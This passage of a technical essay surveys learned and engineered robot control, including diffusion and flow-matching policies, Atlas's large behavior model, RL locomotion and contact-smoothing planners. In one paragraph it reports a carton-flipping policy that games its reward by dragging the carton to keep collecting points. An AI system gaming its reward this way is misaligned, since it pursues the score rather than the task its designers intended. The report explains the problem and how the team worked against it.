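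Their method, which began as a summer internship project at Toyota Research Institute, generates actions in the way image generators produce pictures. For training, the software takes a sequence of actions from a demonstration, together with the camera images from just before it. It adds random noise of a randomly chosen strength to the actions and has a network estimate the noise. Training reduces this error:

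loss = average of |noise − network(images, actions + noise, noise level)|²

To produce a motion, the policy starts from pure noise and the robot's current images. It estimates the noise, removes some of it, and repeats until a usable sequence of actions is left. The images stay the same throughout, so the policy processes them only once. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels but needed only ten of these steps on the robot, which took a tenth of a second on an ordinary graphics card.

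Many newer policies use a close relative called flow matching. *ScaleVLA* (2026), which describes robot models with up to 552 billion parameters, gives a typical version. It mixes noise with a demonstrated chunk, meaning a short sequence of actions, in proportions set by a number τ between 0 and 1:

mixed chunk = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × demonstrated chunk

As τ rises from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from the noise to the demonstrated chunk, with a velocity equal to the chunk minus the noise. The network learns to predict this velocity from the mixture, τ, the images and the robot's state. On the robot, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocities, which *ScaleVLA* does in four steps.

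The left-or-right choice shows why this avoids the useless average. The random starting value selects one of the two moves that people actually made. Suppose the action is a single number and the noise starts at 0.5. At first, even a perfectly trained network can't identify which demonstration the mixture belongs to, so its velocities point roughly towards the middle and the value drifts from 0.50 to 0.38 and then 0.31. By then +1 is clearly the likelier destination, so the velocity reverses and the last two steps lead to 0.42 and 1.00. In the same way, a start at −0.5 ends at −1.00.

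A real chunk contains many numbers, and the policy produces them all together from noise, so the steps of the motion are consistent with one another. A policy that sampled each action separately could go left at one moment and right at the next.

The robot then carries out part of the chunk, takes new images and generates another chunk. MPC follows the same cycle, with a solver in place of the network. Chi and colleagues found that executing eight actions before predicting again worked best for most of the tasks they tested. Executing fewer made the motion less consistent, and executing more made the robot react too slowly.

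Chunks also give the policy more time to compute. At 50 actions per second, as in an example from Stanford (2026) lecture slides, a policy that chose every action separately would have 20 milliseconds for each choice, while one that executed eight actions per chunk would have 160. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) describes a way to save more time by having the robot keep executing the old chunk while the computer prepares the next one.

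A policy of this kind has no written model, but it still partly relies on an implicit one. Suppose an object lies 8 centimetres from its target, and each push by the demonstrator halves the remaining distance. The correct chunk is 4, 2 and 1 centimetres. To output the 2, the network must in effect predict that the first push will leave 4 centimetres. Chi and colleagues work this out for all linear systems and conclude that a learner that copies such behaviour perfectly must implicitly learn a model of the dynamics, or at least the part that matters for the task.

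Learning spares engineers from having to write a model of the surroundings, but some of that model reappears inside the network, where it is hard to inspect. Tedrake compares the process to a Kalman filter, a standard engineered method for estimating a state from a history of noisy measurements. He notes that the comparison is harder to apply now that a single policy may perform many tasks. If even the number of state variables differs from task to task, it's unclear what a shared state would be.

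### The 2025 large behavior model on Atlas

In August 2025, Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute presented a policy of this type on Atlas. They call it a large behavior model (LBM). Tedrake, who led the institute's half of the project, uses the term for any model that takes in sequences of images and outputs robot actions. The Atlas policy has 450 million parameters and uses flow matching. Its inputs are images from the robot's head cameras, proprioception and a written instruction.

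Images arrive 30 times a second. Each time the network runs, it predicts a chunk of 48 actions covering 1.6 seconds. The robot generally executes 24 of them, or 0.8 seconds' worth, before the next prediction. Each action specifies poses for the torso, both hands and both feet, as well as the neck angle and the joint positions of both grippers. With six numbers per pose and seven joints per gripper, each action contains 45 numbers and each chunk 2,160.

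The demonstrations rely on engineered control. An operator wears a virtual-reality headset that shows the view from Atlas's cameras, and the robot follows the operator's movements at the same scale. The operator's commands pass through Boston Dynamics' model predictive controller (MPC), the same system used for Atlas's parkour and dancing, which keeps the robot balanced and stops its limbs from colliding. The operator can therefore concentrate on the objects. The learned policy later sends its commands through the same interface.

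According to a press release from Toyota Research Institute (2025), the model has "direct control of the entire robot" and treats hands and feet almost identically. This is accurate for the choice of poses, but Boston Dynamics' technical account shows that the network replaced the operator and that the MPC-based interface remained beneath it. The work is a good example of an engineered body with learned behaviour on top, even though the press release contrasts it with robots that control walking and manipulation separately.

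In the longest demonstration, Atlas clears a cart holding parts of Spot, the company's four-legged robot. It folds the legs and puts them on a shelf, then pulls out a bin on the bottom shelf and drops the face plates into it. Finally, it turns to a second bin on the floor behind it and moves the remaining parts to a truck by the handful. The robot steps, squats and widens its stance as it works. A separate written prompt starts each of the three stages, so the policy doesn't have to determine their order.

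Early versions of the policy couldn't cope when a part fell to the floor or the lid of the bin closed. The team recorded examples of the robot recovering from such mishaps and retrained the network, without changing the algorithm. In the released video, researchers close the lid of a box and slide the box across the floor while Atlas is working, and the robot adjusts. With the engineered approach used for the parkour course, someone would have had to define each mishap and program the robot to detect and respond to it.

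The team also trained a policy to tie rope, spread a tablecloth, flip a barstool and handle a 22-pound (10-kilogram) car tyre. Boston Dynamics says that rope, cloth and tyres would be extremely difficult to handle with traditional programming, but that the training process is the same for stacking rigid blocks and folding a T-shirt. These tasks are the project's best evidence for learning what engineers find hardest to model. However, the tests used a fixed stand built from Atlas's upper body, which did not have to balance, so they provide little evidence about combining such tasks with an engineered body.

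The policies could also run faster than their teachers. Each predicted action comes with a time at which to carry it out, and by moving these times closer together, the team could run the policies 1.5 to 2 times as fast without much effect on performance. Boston Dynamics' account describes these results and shows videos but gives no success rates.

### Why a fast controller sits underneath

During the 0.8 seconds between predictions, the policy doesn't react to anything new. If Atlas falls like an inverted pendulum with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, an uncorrected balance error grows in that time by a factor of e^(3.3 × 0.8), or about 14. An error of 1 centimetre becomes 14 centimetres, roughly enough to move the balance point from the middle of a foot past the toes. Executing all 48 actions before the next prediction would multiply the error by nearly 200.

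A slow policy can therefore control a fast body only if a faster layer of control runs beneath it. Arms on a fixed base need this too, though less urgently. Chi and colleagues' policy issued ten commands a second, and software interpolated between them to send the arm 125 a second. They also found that their policy did better commanding positions than velocities, contrary to common practice. They suspect that errors accumulate less with positions, which makes sense because a joint controller pulls the arm back to a position target but would leave an offset uncorrected under a velocity command.

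The arithmetic shows only that the robot needs feedback at short intervals, not that engineers have to write the fast layer that provides it. A small network can provide that feedback as well as an optimiser can, as Figure's learned balancing layer demonstrates. The case for engineering this layer is instead that the laws of motion are known, the sensors read most of the state, and the methods had already been used for years on Atlas.

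### Limits that the lower layer passes on

The main objection to this division is that the engineered layer limits what the learned layer can do. With Boston Dynamics' first teleoperation system, the operator could make Atlas crouch for an object on the ground or reach for a high shelf but couldn't make it take a step, so a policy had no demonstrations of stepping to copy. The team then put trackers on the operator's feet and extended the controller to follow the operator's stance, and the only change to the network was a longer list of outputs.

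The repair was quick, which counts in favour of the division, but engineers had to make it, and more data would not have replaced it. Each new kind of movement may need a similar extension. Leaning a hip against a table or hugging a heavy box to the chest involves contact beyond the hands and feet, and the interface has no command for that.

Objects can also move quickly. A plate that slips from a gripper 0.9 metres above the floor lands after 0.43 seconds, about halfway through the 24 actions. To save the plate, the robot would need a fast control loop for its grip as well as for its balance. Boston Dynamics lists force control of the grippers with touch feedback, along with fast dynamic manipulation, as work still to do. The split between fast and slow control therefore doesn't quite match the split between the body and its surroundings.

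Boston Dynamics has itself turned to learning to go beyond the engineered layer. Its *Partnership will focus on using reinforcement learning* sets out plans to use the method for movements such as dynamic running and handling heavy objects with the full body, which requires the arms and legs to work closely together. By 2026 the company was using reinforcement learning to train the new Atlas to move objects, according to Robotics 24/7's *Behind the scenes of how Boston Dynamics trains the Atlas humanoid robot*.

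### Practice ahead of theory

Tedrake's position has also moved. In his 2024 notes he admits he is somewhat disappointed that copying human demonstrations can beat his field's best methods on some problems, though he adds that those problems are arguably more about understanding the world than about dynamics. The Robot Report's *Russ Tedrake to unveil stealth AI startup at Robotics Summit* (2026) reported that by March 2026 he had left Toyota Research Institute and was preparing to unveil a company that would deploy LBMs. He now has a commercial interest in these models' success, but his remarks from that year do more than promote them.

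He told Automated that machine learning's practical success had far outpaced the theory. He said roboticists used to design everything from first principles, but now build systems they don't fully understand and then probe them, as behavioural scientists would, to find out what happened. He expects more data and computing power to bring further gains, but he also wants to understand the systems, partly in case progress stalls.

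In *How Well do Diffusion Policies Learn Kinematic Constraint Manifolds?*, Foland, Cohn, Tedrake and colleagues trained diffusion policies on a two-armed task that rewards keeping to a fixed geometric constraint, as when two hands carry one rigid object. They varied the amount and quality of the data and examined how precisely the policies kept to the constraint. They write that success at the task is not a reliable sign of that precision. With an engineered controller, precision would hardly be in question, because the engineer writes the constraint into the optimisation.

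Tedrake also disputes the common complaint that robots lack data. He argues that video models already contain a good deal of common sense about the physical world, so robot recordings only have to connect that knowledge to a robot's actions. If he is right, much of what a robot learns about its surroundings will come from video of people and things, with a smaller share from teleoperation. He considers deployment outside the laboratory the field's next big milestone and says it will take more work to reach.

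His remarks about walking are the hardest to reconcile with the view that the body's control should be engineered, because control theory understood the body best and learned control worked there too. Years ago, a third of his robotics course covered reinforcement learning, but his students doubted that it would ever scale, and he gradually dropped the topic. Then researchers found that a robot trained in simulation on stairs, bumps and a handful of other variations could walk over almost anything in the real world. He said nobody expected it to be that easy, and he now calls walking "pretty turnkey", if not completely solved.

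## The case for learning control of the body as well

The argument for an engineered body controller assumes that engineers know the physics of the body well enough to model it. For ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog, they didn't. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) could describe the robot's rigid links with standard mechanics, but the motors were harder to model. Each motor drives its joint through a spring, and friction, software delays and an internal feedback loop all affect the torque that reaches the joint. An earlier model of such a motor had nearly a hundred parameters, and the researchers tuned a model of this kind for more than a week without much success.

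They then trained a small neural network to predict the torque from the joint's velocity and the difference between its target and actual angles, each measured at the current moment and 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. They collected over a million training samples from the robot's 12 identical motors in less than four minutes of leg movements. On data held out from training, the network's average error was 0.74 newton-metres, compared with 3.55 for a model in which motors deliver any requested torque at once. The researchers added the network to the simulator in which ANYmal's walking policy was trained. When they used the ideal motor model or the hand-built one instead, the resulting policies could not take a single step on the real robot without falling.

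One reason to learn control of the body was that the body was hard to model. The learned policies ran ANYmal at 1.5 metres per second, 25% above its previous record, and got it up after a fall. Getting up involves only the robot and a flat floor, but as with picking a plate out of a sink, engineers can't write a contact schedule in advance, because the robot's back, knees and shanks can touch the floor or each other in almost any order. The researchers started the robot in nine random poses, one nearly upside down, and it got up every time.

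People still had to write the reward function. Hwangbo and colleagues estimated that this took about two days of work for walking and a week for getting up safely, whereas engineers typically spent months on a controller for each new manoeuvre.

### Thirty-four days of walking in twenty minutes

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cut the training time to under 20 minutes on one graphics card by simulating 4,096 copies of ANYmal at once. Fifty times a second, the policy receives about 150 numbers for each copy, including its speed, tilt, joint angles and joint velocities, the commanded velocity, and the height of the ground at 108 points around it. The policy outputs a target angle for each joint, and a PD loop turns the targets into torques. The simulator then computes the robot's next state and the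 reward.

The most important part of the reward is for following the commanded velocity:

tracking reward = exp(−|commanded velocity − actual velocity|² ÷ 0.25)

If the command is 0.75 metres per second, the reward term for speed is 1 when the robot moves at exactly that speed, 0.78 when it moves at 0.5 metres per second, and 0.11 when it stands still. Eight other terms reward turning at the commanded rate and taking longer steps, and penalise things like bouncing, large torques, jerky commands and collisions. None of them specifies a gait. The policy always learned to trot, though it sometimes dragged a leg until the researchers adjusted the weights of the terms.

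The learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), tries to maximise the expected value of this sum, where r is the reward at each step:

r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward one second (50 steps) ahead counts for 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61 of an immediate one. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the sum from the robot's current situation. The policy varies its actions at random. If an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the next update makes it more likely in similar situations, and if it turns out worse, less likely. Each copy takes 24 steps between updates, which gives 98,304 samples per update. After 1,500 updates the robots have taken 147 million steps, which would take a single robot 34 days.

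Robots that start on steep stairs fall over and learn little, so the difficulty has to adapt to their progress. Rudin and colleagues borrowed levels from video games. A robot that walks off the edge of its patch of terrain moves up a level, and one that covers less than half the commanded distance moves down. Step height on the stairs increases from 5 to 20 centimetres across the levels. The researchers also randomised the ground friction for each robot, added noise to the sensor readings and pushed the robots every ten seconds.

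They then put the finished network on the real ANYmal without further training, and it walked up and down stairs. Its weak point was its map of the ground, which it built from laser scans. Errors in this map led the researchers to limit the robot's speed to 0.6 metres per second.

### A teacher that has the answers

A year earlier, a related group had trained ANYmal to cross rough ground without any map (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020, *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*). They used only proprioception because cameras and laser scanners can't reliably measure how slippery or soft the ground is, and they fail in snow, water and thick vegetation. When the group trained such a policy directly by RL, the robot did not learn to balance and walk within a reasonable time.

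They split the training in two. First, RL trained a teacher policy that received information available only in a simulator, including the exact shape of the ground around each foot, the contact forces and the friction. The teacher compressed this into a short list of numbers, which it used along with the robot's own state to choose an action. Next, they trained a student policy that received only the last two seconds of proprioception. Its loss was:

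loss = (teacher's action − student's action)² + (teacher's list − student's list)²

The student controlled the simulated robot during this stage, while the teacher supplied the correct answer for every situation the student got into. This counters the distribution shift that weakens plain behaviour cloning. The researchers also kept adjusting the terrain so that the robot could cross it between 50% and 90% of the time.

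The simulator contained only rigid ground, such as hills, steps and stairs, but the real robot walked through mud, snow, rubble, undergrowth and running water. It climbed steps of up to 13.4 centimetres with a 10-kilogram load, 22.7% of its weight, although the simulator had never included such a load. The policy also controlled two robots through four one-hour missions in an underground robotics contest without a failure.

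Lee and colleagues acknowledge the limit of a blind policy: "If the machine is commanded to walk off a cliff, it will." Their controller also kept some engineered parts, including a basic stepping motion for each leg that the network adjusted. Rudin and colleagues later did without the stepping motion, but other groups still use hand-written motions temporarily during training. In *CTBC*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) taught two-legged robots on wheels to climb stairs by feel, using a pre-set leg lift that starts when a wheel hits a step. The lift's influence shrinks to zero during training, so the finished policy has to lift the leg on its own.

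### Atlas learns from human motion

A commanded velocity is enough to define walking but not a cartwheel. Motion tracking instead rewards the robot according to how closely it follows a recorded movement. Boston Dynamics began using this method on Atlas with the RAI Institute, a research organisation led by Marc Raibert, who built the early hopping machines. Boston Dynamics (2025) announced that the partnership was meant to produce movements with complicated contacts "without imposing strict requirements". Boston Dynamics' *Walk Run Crawl RL Fun* presents the resulting policies, which used human motion capture and animation as references.

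Training each manoeuvre took data from about 150 million simulator runs, according to RAI Institute's *Reinforcement Learning Accelerates Humanoid Behavior Production* (2025). The announcement does not define a run. The total would be about 35 days of practice, close to the total for ANYmal, if a run is one control step of a fiftieth of a second, but more than 28 years if it is a complete six-second manoeuvre.

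Sleiman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ZEST*, give the full method. Software first fits the human movement to Atlas's proportions. The policy then receives the next pose in the recording, the robot's joint angles and velocities, its tilt and rate of turn, and the policy's own previous action. There is no camera and no estimate of where the robot is in the room. The policy outputs only a correction:

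joint target = angle in the recording + scale × correction

Seven reward terms compare the robot with the recording. The term for trunk position falls from 1 to 0.78 when the error is 0.4 metres, and to 0.21 when it is 1 metre. This tolerance lets the policy depart from recordings that are physically impossible, such as a motion reconstructed from phone video in which the feet slide. In the hardest movements, simulated robots fall before they can learn anything, so the simulator applies an extra supporting force to the torso and removes it as the tracking improves. Training one skill takes about ten hours on a single graphics card.

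Atlas learned a forward roll, an army crawl and a short breakdance this way. All three put the forearms, back or torso on the floor, but Boston Dynamics' MPC software supports contact only through the hands and feet. The authors believe these are the first dynamic movements of this kind on a full-size humanoid.

The method still depends on physical modelling. The waist and ankles of the Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid, move through linkages that change how much the motors' inertia resists each joint's motion. Sleiman and colleagues trained one set of policies with the linkages included in the calculation and another without them. Both sets did about equally well in simulation, but on the robot those trained without the linkages failed consistently in all three movements tested, while the others worked. Engineers also use a textbook formula to set the gains of the PD loop under the policy,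 Kp = Iω² and Kd = 2Iω, where I is the effective inertia and ω sets the speed of response. With I = 0.5 and ω = 10, this gives 50 and 10, the same gains that held the elbow steady without overshoot.

The researchers also assumed flat ground with good grip, and every skill on the real robots had its own policy. But adding a skill has become fairly routine. In *Can Football Teach a Robot to Move*, the Boston Dynamics engineers Shu and Abe describe a football trick that Atlas learned for the 2026 World Cup, with the equivalent of a year of practice in 24 hours. They say the policies for almost all of Atlas's skills worked on the robot at the first attempt.

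### Figure's argument against separate controllers

In its January 2026 account of Helix 02, the system behind the dishwasher demonstration, Figure argues that walking and handling objects are hard to separate cleanly, because lifting something shifts the robot's balance and stepping forward changes what it can reach. The company says conventional systems switch between separate controllers, so the robot walks, stops, steadies itself, reaches, grasps and walks again. The switching is slow and makes it hard to use the whole body for one action. In the demonstration, when its hands are full, the robot raises the dishwasher door with a foot and pushes a drawer shut with its hip, which the pose interface on the 2025 Atlas had no command for using.

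Helix 02 has three layers, all learned. The slowest, System 2, interprets the scene and instructions such as "Carry the bowls to the counter", and passes an encoded goal to System 1. System 1 combines this goal with input from cameras in the head and palms, fingertip touch sensors and proprioception. It outputs targets for every joint, including the legs and individual fingers, 200 times a second. System 0 tracks these targets and keeps the robot balanced, issuing motor commands 1,000 times a second. Figure gives a size only for System 0, which has 10 million parameters.

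Like the Atlas policies, System 0 learned by motion tracking in simulation, but it used a single network trained on more than 1,000 hours of human movement. Figure says System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. The line count shows how much engineered software the company removed from the robot, but little about how well that software worked. It also excludes the code for the simulator and for fitting human movements to the robot.

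The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that Figure published no error rates and did not say how many attempts the video took. The dishes were plastic, and it is unclear how the robot would cope with a different kitchen. If each of the task's 61 actions worked 99% of the time and any failure ended the run, the robot would finish 54% of its runs. Figure says the robot can recover from errors, which would improve the odds, but a single video can't show by how much.

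The other objection is that Helix 02, which Figure calls a single neural system, still has three layers. As in the 2025 Atlas, one layer chooses poses using cameras and a faster one keeps the robot upright using body sensors. Helix 02 differs in that its fast layer is learned, the interface covers every joint, and new targets arrive every 5 milliseconds, whereas the Atlas policy made a new prediction only every 0.8 seconds.

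Figure's argument about coupling is a sound reason to control the arms and legs together, but the controller does not have to be learned. Boston Dynamics' MPC, which uses an optimiser, already adjusted Atlas's whole body as the robot followed an operator's hands and feet. Learning has a clearer advantage where the body touches things in places that engineers did not list in advance.

### Lifting a fridge by feel

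Six Degrees of Robotics' *Manipulation Is the New Frontier* describes a video Boston Dynamics released on May 18, 2026, in which Atlas wraps both arms around a mini-fridge, lifts it, walks it to a table, and turns its torso 180° to put it down. Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi, who work on Atlas, chose the task because they see gaps in the usual camera-based policies, which need constant camera feedback even to guide a movement, touch objects mostly with the fingertips, and almost always handle light objects.

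The team started with a simple animation of the lift, including a half-turn of the torso that a person could not have demonstrated. Training rewarded the robot for staying close to the animation and for keeping the fridge in the same position and orientation in its grippers. During practice, the simulator pushed and pulled on the robot and the fridge. It also varied the fridge's weight and location, the friction of the floor and of the grip, and the strength of the motors. Atlas practised for millions of simulated hours. The engineers then tested the policy on the physical robot and used the results to adjust the training.

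The simulated fridges weighed 50 to 70 pounds (23 to 32 kilograms), but the real robot moved one that weighed more than 100 pounds (45 kilograms) with its contents. The engineers had filled it with objects from around the lab, so the weight was uneven and shifted during the lift. According to TechRadar's *We have not seen the limits of what Atlas can do*, the fridge in the video weighed 50 pounds, and the 100-pound lifts were in laboratory tests. Rodriguez and colleagues write that Atlas got the move down "very consistently" but do not say how many attempts it made.

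The extra weight affects the robot's balance. If Atlas, which weighs 90 kilograms, holds a 23-kilogram fridge 0.4 metres in front of its own centre of mass, their combined centre of mass is 23 × 0.4 ÷ 113 = 0.08 metres ahead of the robot's. If the fridge weighs 45 kilograms, the distance is 0.13 metres, so the robot has to lean back further to keep the combined centre of mass over its feet, and nobody enters the fridge's weight beforehand.

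Rodriguez and colleagues say that perception in this task "is done implicitly from body proprioception". The elbow with the plate shows how this can work. Its PD loop has a gain of 50, and the forearm sagged 0.04 radians under the plate's weight. Multiplying the gain by this gap between the target and measured angles gives the missing torque, 50 × 0.04 = 2 newton-metres, which at 0.4 metres from the joint corresponds to a weight of half a kilogram. A policy that receives its previous action and the joint angles, as in *ZEST*, has the same information for every joint. It does not need to calculate the weight, as long as its corrections grow with the load.

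Lee and colleagues looked for this kind of inference inside their walking policy. After training, they froze the policy and trained a separate decoder network to reconstruct the terrain and the contacts from the policy's internal activations. When a front foot hit a step, the decoder reconstructed higher ground ahead of the robot, with more uncertainty. The uncertainty stayed high after the robot had climbed the step, which may reflect a prediction of more rough ground. A decoder can find information that a policy never uses, so the researchers also measured which past sensor readings most affected the height of the next step, and found that readings from the moment of the collision had a strong effect.

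Rodriguez and colleagues report no such test for the fridge, but the policy's success across different weights suggests that it responds to the load in a similar way. If so, the controller models part of the outside world even though its sensors measure only the robot.

A robot can't sense an object through proprioception until it touches the object. Sleiman and colleagues tested a policy that makes the G1 climb a 75-centimetre box without seeing it. Every trial succeeded when the robot started within 10 centimetres and 0.3 radians (17°) of the expected position, the range used in training. Outside that range it sometimes failed. The policy for the fridge also tolerates some variation in where the fridge stands, but it can't locate one across a room.

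### Why camera images make practice expensive

The fridge policy could practise for so long partly because it needed no images. Before each update, the 4,096 simulated ANYmals produce 98,304 samples of about 150 numbers each, or roughly 60 megabytes at four bytes per number. Adding one 640 × 480 colour image to each sample would raise the total to about 90 gigabytes, some 1,500 times as much. Images of 128 × 128 pixels would still need almost 5 gigabytes, and the computer would have to render every one of them. With less memory free, it can simulate fewer robots at once, so the same amount of practice takes longer.

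Menlo's *From walking to flipping* (2026) describes this problem as faced by a team that had taught its humanoid, Asimov, to walk and then wanted it to flip cartons on a moving conveyor belt. A robot can rely on proprioception to walk on flat ground, but it has to locate each carton before touching it.

Menlo lists three ways to bring in vision. The first is to train the policy with RL directly on images, as an earlier grasping system called QT-Opt did, which works but takes an enormous amount of practice. The second is to have separate software estimate the carton's position and feed it to the policy. Training then takes little compute, but the policy fails whenever the estimate is wrong, for example when an arm blocks the view. The third, which Menlo chose, is the teacher-and-student method. A teacher policy is trained with RL in 16,384 parallel simulations, with the carton's exact position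 as an input. A student policy then learns to reproduce the teacher's actions from camera images and proprioception. Only the student needs images, and imitation requires far fewer of them than RL.

The reward was just as troublesome. Menlo's first version rewarded the policy for being near the carton, so the robot stood next to it and never flipped it. After one correction, the robot shoved the carton over without grasping it, and after another, it dragged the carton slowly along the belt to keep collecting points for progress. The team ended up with 18 reward terms, and the robot still could not flip the carton cleanly.

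As part of the solution, a person demonstrated one flip by steering the simulated arms, and the policy received a small bonus for moving in a similar style. The team also replaced most of the continuous rewards with one-time rewards for completing each stage, such as 20 points for the flip and 40 for letting go of the carton safely. By August 2026 the camera-based student could flip cartons in simulation, but the team had not yet tried it on the robot.

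### A boundary set by the cost of simulation

These results suggest another explanation for why some robot skills came so much earlier than others. The line may run between what engineers can simulate cheaply and what people have to demonstrate, with the body and the surroundings on both sides of it. The two explanations agree about walking and about folding cloth, but they disagree about tasks in between:

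| Task | Depends on an object? | Cheap to simulate? | Main training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting up after a fall | No | Yes | RL |
| Climbing a box by feel | Yes | Yes | RL |
| Lifting a fridge by feel | Yes | Yes | RL |
| Flipping a carton with cameras | Yes | Contacts yes, images no | RL, then imitation |
| Spreading a tablecloth | Yes | No | Imitation of people |

The box and the fridge are part of the robot's surroundings, as the tablecloth is, but their training has more in common with getting up after a fall, so the difference between body and surroundings does not decide the method. A simulator can represent a fridge with a shape, a mass and a few friction values, and varying those covers much of what can go wrong. A tablecloth is harder to represent this way because it can fold in any number of ways.

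The table is weak evidence on its own, since each team picked tasks that suited its method. In a clear exception, Boston Dynamics used human demonstrations to teach its 2025 policy to stack rigid blocks, even though the physics of blocks is about as easy to simulate as that of a fridge. The difficulty of simulating physics therefore can't be the whole explanation. Stacking blocks also requires cameras, and someone has to define success at each stage, which Menlo found very difficult even for a single carton. Simulation and demonstration can also be combined. The Atlas policies learned in simulation how to carry out movements that came from people or animators.

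Mud is harder to explain, because Lee and colleagues did not simulate it. Their policy could cross it because the robot only had to keep moving, so the mud's final shape made no difference. Mud made the robot slip and trapped its feet, but training on rigid steps with varied friction had already exposed the policy to similar disturbances. When a robot handles a shirt, the shirt's final shape is the whole purpose of the task, and the forces on the robot's arms reveal little about it. The fridge is an intermediate case because its position matters, but the joint sensors register much of what it does while Atlas holds it against its body.

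This version of the explanation also accounts for why the body seemed the natural place for engineering. A robot's body takes little compute to simulate, its sensors produce few numbers, and a recorded movement or a commanded speed can serve as the goal. These properties suit both hand-written controllers and RL.

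## The case for modelling objects and contacts explicitly

In 2023, three years before Atlas lifted a fridge by feel, its engineers gave its controller a model of a heavy plank so that the robot could carry it. Roboticists who favour this approach attribute the difficulty of handling objects to poor models and slow solvers, which engineers can improve. With a model, a controller can predict the effect of a load before the robot senses it and keep forces and joints within set limits. When something goes wrong, engineers can compare the prediction with what happened.

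### A plank inside the controller

The MPC that Atlas used for parkour and dancing treated the robot as one body with a centre of mass and an inertia. For the 2023 demonstration, Boston Dynamics extended the model to include every joint, the momentum of every link, and the forces between the robot and the object in its hands. At each update, the controller starts from the robot's measured state and the best estimate of the object's state, then chooses forces and predicts their effect on the robot and the object.

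The plank weighed 7.5 kilograms. If a 90-kilogram robot holds it half a metre in front of its own centre of mass, the combined centre of mass moves forward by 7.5 × 0.5 ÷ 97.5 = 0.04 metres. In the pendulum model, this offset doubles in 0.21 seconds if nothing corrects it. A controller that models the plank can lean the robot back before it takes the weight, whereas one that treats the plank as an unknown disturbance would start correcting only once the robot had begun to tip.

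The controller can also let the object move out of position to keep the robot balanced. In one simulation, a basketball hits Atlas at 20 metres per second while the robot is standing on one foot. Atlas falls if its hands are empty, but stays up if it is holding a long pole, which it moves as a tightrope walker would. Staying up would have been much harder if the controller had made the pole follow a fixed path.

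Atlas also threw a 7.8-kilogram tool bag onto a scaffold during a 180-degree jump. Engineers supplied a jump from the robot's library and a path for the bag, and the optimiser combined them into one motion. Controlling the legs and arms separately would not have worked, because the throw pushes the robot back while it is in mid-air and can't push against the floor. If a 90-kilogram robot throws the bag forward at 4 metres per second, the recoil pushes the robot back at 7.8 × 4 ÷ 90 ≈ 0.35 metres per second.

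The engineers had to provide the object's physical properties, the reference motions and the bag's path. As Boston Dynamics describes it, the controller sets how hard the robot pushes on an object it is holding, but not where it grips the object. As long as the grip holds, the contact mode stays the same, which keeps the optimisation fairly smooth. The optimisation is much harder when fingers land, slide and let go, because each additional contact point triples the number of possible modes.

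### Why a push has no gradient before it touches

Many optimisers improve an action in small steps, guided by the gradient, which is the change in the result per unit change in the action. Suppose a finger is 2 centimetres from a box, both can move only along a line, and the box stops as soon as the finger does. If the finger moves forward by u centimetres, then

movement of the box = max(0, u − 2)

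The box stays still at both u = 0 and u = 0.1, so the gradient is zero and gives the optimiser no direction. Once the finger touches the box, the gradient jumps to 1.

Averaging over random perturbations restores the missing information. Suppose the software adds −3, 0 or +3 centimetres to the push with equal probability. At u = 0 the box moves 0, 0 or 1 centimetre, an average of 0.333. At u = 0.1 it moves 0, 0 or 1.1 centimetres, an average of 0.367. The average rises by a third of the extra push, so the gradient is now 1/3, which is also the share of tries that reach the box. In general,

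smoothed f(u) = average of f(u + w)

where w is the random perturbation. If w follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, the gradient is about 0.25 when the finger is 2 centimetres away, but only 0.0004 at 10 centimetres. The method therefore works only near contact, and a planner needs some other way to bring the hand close.

Reinforcement learning does something similar when it tries random variations of an action and learns from the results. Pang, Suh and colleagues (2022), in *Global Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Local Smoothing of Quasi-dynamic Contact Models*, see this as one reason why it has coped with contact where model-based methods struggled. They also show that a formula can replace the random tries. In their example of a cart driven against a wall, the hard rule max(0, x) becomes

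½ × (x + √(x² + c))

The finger and box follow the same hard rule, with x = u − 2. If c = 1 and the finger is 2 centimetres short, the formula predicts that the box moves 0.12 centimetres, with a gradient of 0.05, so in effect the finger pushes the box weakly from a distance. As c shrinks to zero, the formula approaches the original rule. For the cart, the researchers proved that the formula gives the same result as averaging over a particular distribution of perturbations. In tests on more complex systems, the two methods behaved alike.

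### From one push to a whole plan

Following a gradient leads only to nearby improvements. To move the box towards itself, the finger first has to go round to the far side, and the box gets no closer while it does. Pang and colleagues therefore combined smoothing with a rapidly exploring random tree, a standard search method that builds a branching set of reachable states.

In each round, the software picks a random target pose for the object, uses the smoothed model to find the stored state that can most easily reach it, and takes one step from there. It calculates the result of that step with the unsmoothed contact rules, so the imaginary force at a distance guides the search but never moves the object in the plan. In some rounds, the software instead gives the hand a new grip while the object stays still.

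On a desktop computer, 1,000 rounds took 3 seconds for pushing a box across a flat surface, 31 seconds for turning a ball in a 16-joint hand, and 117 seconds for picking up a plate by pressing it against a wall. Using random averaging instead of the formula took 1.4 to 3.5 times as long. Without any smoothing, the search did much worse.

The researchers then carried out the plans without feedback. Tasks on a flat surface mostly went as planned, including one in which two real robot arms turned a bucket. In a more detailed simulator, however, the hand dropped plates, missed door handles and sometimes let the ball roll off its palm. The planning model discards momentum at every step, as though objects stopped the moment the robot stopped pushing, which makes it possible to plan further ahead in fewer steps. This approximation is good for a bucket that rubs against a table but poor for a ball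 on a palm.

*Dexterous Contact-Rich Manipulation via the Contact Trust Region* (Suh, Pang and colleagues, 2025) added feedback and limits on the contact forces. A smoothed model's gradient applies in both directions, so if the model predicts that an advancing finger pushes the box, it also predicts that a retreating finger pulls it back. The method therefore rules out any action whose predicted contact force would pull on the object or exceed the friction limit, much as walking controllers do for feet. The resulting MPC solved each problem in about 5 milliseconds for two arms moving a bucket, and in 99 milliseconds for a hand turning a 6-centimetre cube.

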